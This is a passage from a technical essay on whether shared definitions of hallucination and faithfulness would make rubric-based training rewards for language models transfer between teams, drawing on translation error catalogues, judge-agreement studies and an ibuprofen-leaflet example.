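Liu and colleagues say that their definition covers earlier ones, including the rule that a summary may contain only supported content. But the first two rows differ because the formula flags only false claims, and a claim that the source doesn't mention is normally unknown rather than false. The formula matches the support rule only if the designer also states that anything absent from the source counts as false. The paper's summarization example calls the article "complete", which might imply this, but every claim the example labels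 false also contradicts the article.

In the paper's discussion, Liu and colleagues limit "hallucination" to errors in a model's internal picture of the world. They exclude cases where a model represents its uncertainty internally but has learned to sound confident. The formula flags both kinds of error because it depends only on the output and the reference. A judge that reads only the output can't tell them apart either, so a reward would have to use the formula.

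Liu and colleagues acknowledge that designers still have to decide how to extract claims and handle hedged ones. They also accept that open questions have no complete reference world, and recommend a limited, dated source such as a snapshot of Wikipedia. The template works best in artificial settings such as chess, where a program can check every claim against the board.

### Translation errors as a precedent

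Machine translation has come closest to a shared standard for errors with Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), a catalogue of error types such as additions, omissions and mistranslations. Annotators mark each faulty passage and label the error's type and severity. MQM is widely used in translation research, and developers have trained automatic scorers on its annotations and used such scorers as rewards.

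The meaning of "addition" carries over well between translation projects because the reference is always the text being translated, whereas hallucination criteria have no fixed reference. For example, if a translation of the ibuprofen leaflet includes the sentence about 1969, that sentence is an error even though it is true.

However, a common catalogue doesn't determine the score. Suppose one translation has a single major error and another has four minor ones. Deducting five points for a major error and one for a minor error makes the second translation score higher, but deducting only three for a major error makes the first score higher. Two scorers trained on MQM annotations may also learn to weight errors differently, so gains under one may not persist under the other, even with a shared catalogue.

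Translation researchers also continue to use other measures and error schemes. Belz and colleagues left detailed translation errors out of QCET because the taxonomies in use "differ too widely in granularity and meaning". Yang and colleagues found that more than 80% of translation papers still reported BLEU, an older measure of word overlap with a reference translation.

### The argument for shared definitions

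The claim that shared definitions would make rewards transferable depends on four premises:

1. Rewards with the same label measure different things.
2. This difference causes a material part of failed transfer.
3. Different judges would apply a shared definition alike.
4. A definition that is right for one task is right for another.

### Same label, different measure

There is strong evidence that the definitions differ. For example, Valjakka and colleagues' support rule and factual rule give opposite verdicts on a true claim that the source doesn't contain, and the citation rewards of DR Tulu and DeepRubric can rank the same two reports in opposite orders.

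One could object that such differences rarely matter in training. Howcroft and colleagues reduced 204 names to 71 criteria, so much of the variety was only in the names. Most of those evaluations also did not concern truth, and none was a rubric-based reward. If two definitions lead to the same verdicts, training on either will produce the same model, even if their wording differs.

The force of this reply depends on how often the definitions disagree. Suppose they give different verdicts on a share $q$ of responses, and these disagreements are independent of one another. The chance that a group of $G$ responses contains at least one is

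$$1-(1-q)^G$$

If two definitions lead to different labels for 5% of responses, and these disagreements are independent, a group of 16 responses has a 56% chance of containing at least one. The true figure is probably lower because disagreements tend to cluster on certain prompts. Even so, such a small difference in labels could change a large share of updates.

A developer can estimate $q$ before training by having one judge grade a sample of the policy's responses under both definitions. Grading the sample twice under the same definition shows how much of the disagreement is noise.

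### Definitions as a cause of failed transfer

Liu and colleagues argue that a model can get better at faithful summaries and worse at factual accuracy because the two tests use different reference worlds. They don't test this explanation.

Amatya and colleagues provide better evidence, though it concerns measurement rather than training. Changing the reference from web search to Wikipedia moved two trained models from slightly behind the untrained one to ahead of it.

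The main objection is that transfer can fail for many other reasons, which shared definitions would not fix. Amatya and colleagues found that the same abstention rule produced opposite behaviour under different training settings, and Wang and colleagues found that the same reward greatly improved one model's grounding but barely changed another's.

To find out how much the definition contributes, researchers would need to keep the test fixed. Let $g(i,j)$ be the gain of a model trained with definition $i$ and tested with definition $j$. Comparing $g(A,A)$ with $g(A,B)$ would mislead, because one definition may be easier to satisfy than the other. The better comparison is

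$$\text{loss from the definition} = g(B,B) - g(A,B)$$

Suppose that on team B's test, a model trained with B's definition gains 12 points and a model trained with team A's definition gains 8. The different definition reduces the gain by 4 points. If a third model, trained with B's definition but a different judge, gains only 5 points, changing the judge reduces the gain by 7. Agreeing on a definition would then prevent the 4-point loss but not the larger loss from changing the judge.

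Neither Amatya and colleagues nor Wang and colleagues ran this comparison. The second premise is plausible, but the size of the effect is unknown.

### Whether judges apply one definition alike

Howcroft and colleagues had difficulty applying their own categories consistently. In their second test, nine annotators identified which criterion each evaluation in a set of papers had measured. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.12 for all nine and 0.25 for the five who agreed most with the others. For the type of rating scale, which is more concrete, it was 0.39 and 0.64 for the same two groups. However, the papers often left out information the annotators needed, whereas a judge grading a response has its full text.

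Evidence from graded responses is mixed. Valjakka and colleagues' two annotators agreed closely when applying a written factual rule, and training with the three judges in *MedAgent-R1* produced similar models. But GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 applied the same support prompt very differently.

Yang and colleagues examined 70 papers that reported both model and human judgments. Model judges agreed moderately well with people on overall quality, but the median correlations for fluency and coherence were around 0.4 or lower. A judge can therefore do well overall and badly on a specific quality, though fluency and coherence don't concern truth, so the result may not hold for faithfulness. Shan and Shao report that judges' consistency across languages is also low, with a kappa of about 0.3. A definition that works in English may therefore need separate testing in other languages.

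Teams can also change a shared definition when they explain it. Hu and colleagues wrote five descriptions of grammaticality, ranging from a short phrase to a description of each score. The simplest covers whether a text is free of grammatical errors. The detailed one also includes misspellings, which QCET treats as a separate criterion.

Verdicts may shift during training as well, which Shan and Shao call semantic drift. They propose measuring it on a fixed set of responses. If $s_0$ and $s_t$ are the judge's scores for criterion $c$ at the start and at step $t$, then

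$$\text{Drift}(c,t) = 1 - \text{corr}(s_t, s_0)$$

This measure can detect a change in a judge that is itself being trained. If the judge stays the same, its scores for the fixed responses will hardly change, and the measure will stay near zero even if the policy has begun to write kinds of responses that nobody considered when defining the criterion. Adding recent responses with human labels would help cover this case. Shan and Shao note that the measure still needs testing.

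A standard would need labeled test cases as well as a definition. Even with both, two judges that each get 95% of cases right could disagree on up to 10% of them. If they disagreed on 10% of responses, independently from one response to the next, 81% of groups of 16 responses would contain at least one on which they differ. Consistent errors matter most, such as always passing true claims that are missing from the source, and shared test cases could reveal them.

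Han and Kim's rewritten clauses made judges agree more with each other on summaries, but not more with people. The labels on the test cases should therefore come from the intended definition rather than from a vote among judges.

### One definition for several tasks

The fourth premise is false as a general claim, since the support rule suits summaries but penalises true background in answers to open questions.

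Shan and Shao identify the same assumption in training methods that apply one constitution, or fixed set of principles, to every prompt. *Rubrics as Rewards* partly tests this assumption by comparing generic criteria with prompt-specific rubrics, and the generic criteria did worse. But the generic criteria were also less detailed, so the comparison doesn't show what happens when a detailed rubric from one domain is used in another.

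There are two good arguments for shared definitions. First, similar tasks can use the same definition. Summaries of contracts and of patient records can both use the support rule, for example, and different translation projects can share a definition of an addition. Second, tasks can share Liu and colleagues' template while using different reference worlds.

Under the template reply, teams keep a common vocabulary, but much of the claim about transfer no longer holds. If one reward uses a leaflet as its reference and another uses medical records, we have no reason to expect gains under the first to persist under the second. The argument is therefore strongest for teams that share a task and a type of reference, and whose judges pass the same test cases.

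### Declaring a definition instead of imposing one

A taxonomy can still be useful if each team keeps its own definition but has to state it. *The Human Evaluation Datasheet 1.0* (2021), an early example, is a form on which researchers record the type of quality, the aspect of the output and the frame of reference for each criterion. Liu and colleagues similarly ask benchmark designers to state the reference world, the view and the conflict policy.

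The table shows which choices QCET and the unified definition settle.

| Choice | QCET | Unified definition |
|---|---|---|
| Unit the judge examines | Left to the experiment | Claims, extracted as the designer decides |
| Reference | General type, such as input or outside source | Stated in full |
| Claims absent from the reference | Depends on the criterion chosen | Unclear unless the designer states a rule |
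| Conflicts between sources | Left to the experiment | Stated in full |
| Partial support and exemptions | Left to the experiment | Left to the designer |
| Combining verdicts | Left to the experiment | One false claim is enough |

A reward needs all six, along with a rule for responses that make no claims. A declaration for the ibuprofen task could read:

The reward checks each factual claim in the final answer against the uploaded leaflet. A claim passes only if the leaflet supports all of it, so claims the leaflet doesn't mention fail. If the leaflet contradicts itself, the answer must say so. Warnings that the leaflet may be wrong are exempt. The score is the share of claims that pass, or zero if there are no claims.

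Another team could compare this declaration with its own to see where the two rewards might disagree. If the only difference is the exemption for warnings, the team can collect responses that contain such warnings and estimate how often they occur. Without adopting the exemption, it can predict which gains are unlikely to carry over.

A declaration can't ensure that the judge follows it, so the labeled test cases are still needed. Some choices are also hard to state in advance because people often discover exemptions only while grading.

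Getting researchers to fill in such forms may be harder than designing them. Gehrmann, Clark and Sellam (2022) observe in *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* that few improved evaluation methods come into wide use among researchers. Yang and colleagues had two annotators check 183 mentions of automatic metrics in 50 papers. The annotators agreed that only 21% of the mentions stated which criterion the metric measured.

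Developers of rubric-based rewards already have to write instructions for the judge, so publishing them with a few dozen borderline cases would take little extra work. Regulation could add pressure to publish them. Belz and colleagues suggest that standards supporting the European Union's AI Act could use QCET's criteria to check whether a developer's evaluation measures what the law requires.

### General criteria and rubrics for one prompt

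Prompt-specific rubrics can avoid much of the problem. Shan and Shao describe a constitution as a prior, a set of expectations about good responses before anyone sees the prompt. A prompt-specific rubric is those expectations updated once the prompt is known. In one system they discuss, a general criterion about mathematical accuracy developed during training into a check that the answer is 144, which two judges are unlikely to interpret differently.

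The same approach works for facts that a response should contain, such as a dose limit. If every criterion were this specific, teams would have less need for a shared definition.

But nobody can list every false or unsupported statement a response might add. A rubric for the ibuprofen question can require the correct dose and warning, but its writer can't foresee an invented side effect or the sentence about 1969. The rubric needs at least one general criterion to cover such statements, and that criterion needs a definition. Prompt-specific rubrics also depend on whoever writes them, usually another language model. If that model misinterprets the task, it can write a precise criterion for the wrong thing.

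Some methods combine the two. Shan and Shao describe one, RLCF, that uses a checklist for each prompt together with universal criteria and programs that verify some requirements. For rewards about truth, a general criterion could fix the unit, the threshold and the scoring, while the rubric for each prompt supplies the reference and any exemptions:

| Patient's request | Reference | Exemption |
|---|---|---|
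| "What does this leaflet say about the dose?" | The leaflet | A warning that the printed dose looks wrong |
| "How should I take this medicine?" | Current medical guidance, with the leaflet as a secondary source | General advice to ask a pharmacist |

This keeps the scoring rule the same across prompts while letting the source of truth vary. The choice of reference is then the riskiest part of the rubric. If a model writes the rubric and selects the leaflet as the reference for the second request, a judge that follows the rubric perfectly will penalise a response for correcting a misprinted dose. A developer who reviews only a sample of the generated rubrics should therefore check the references first.
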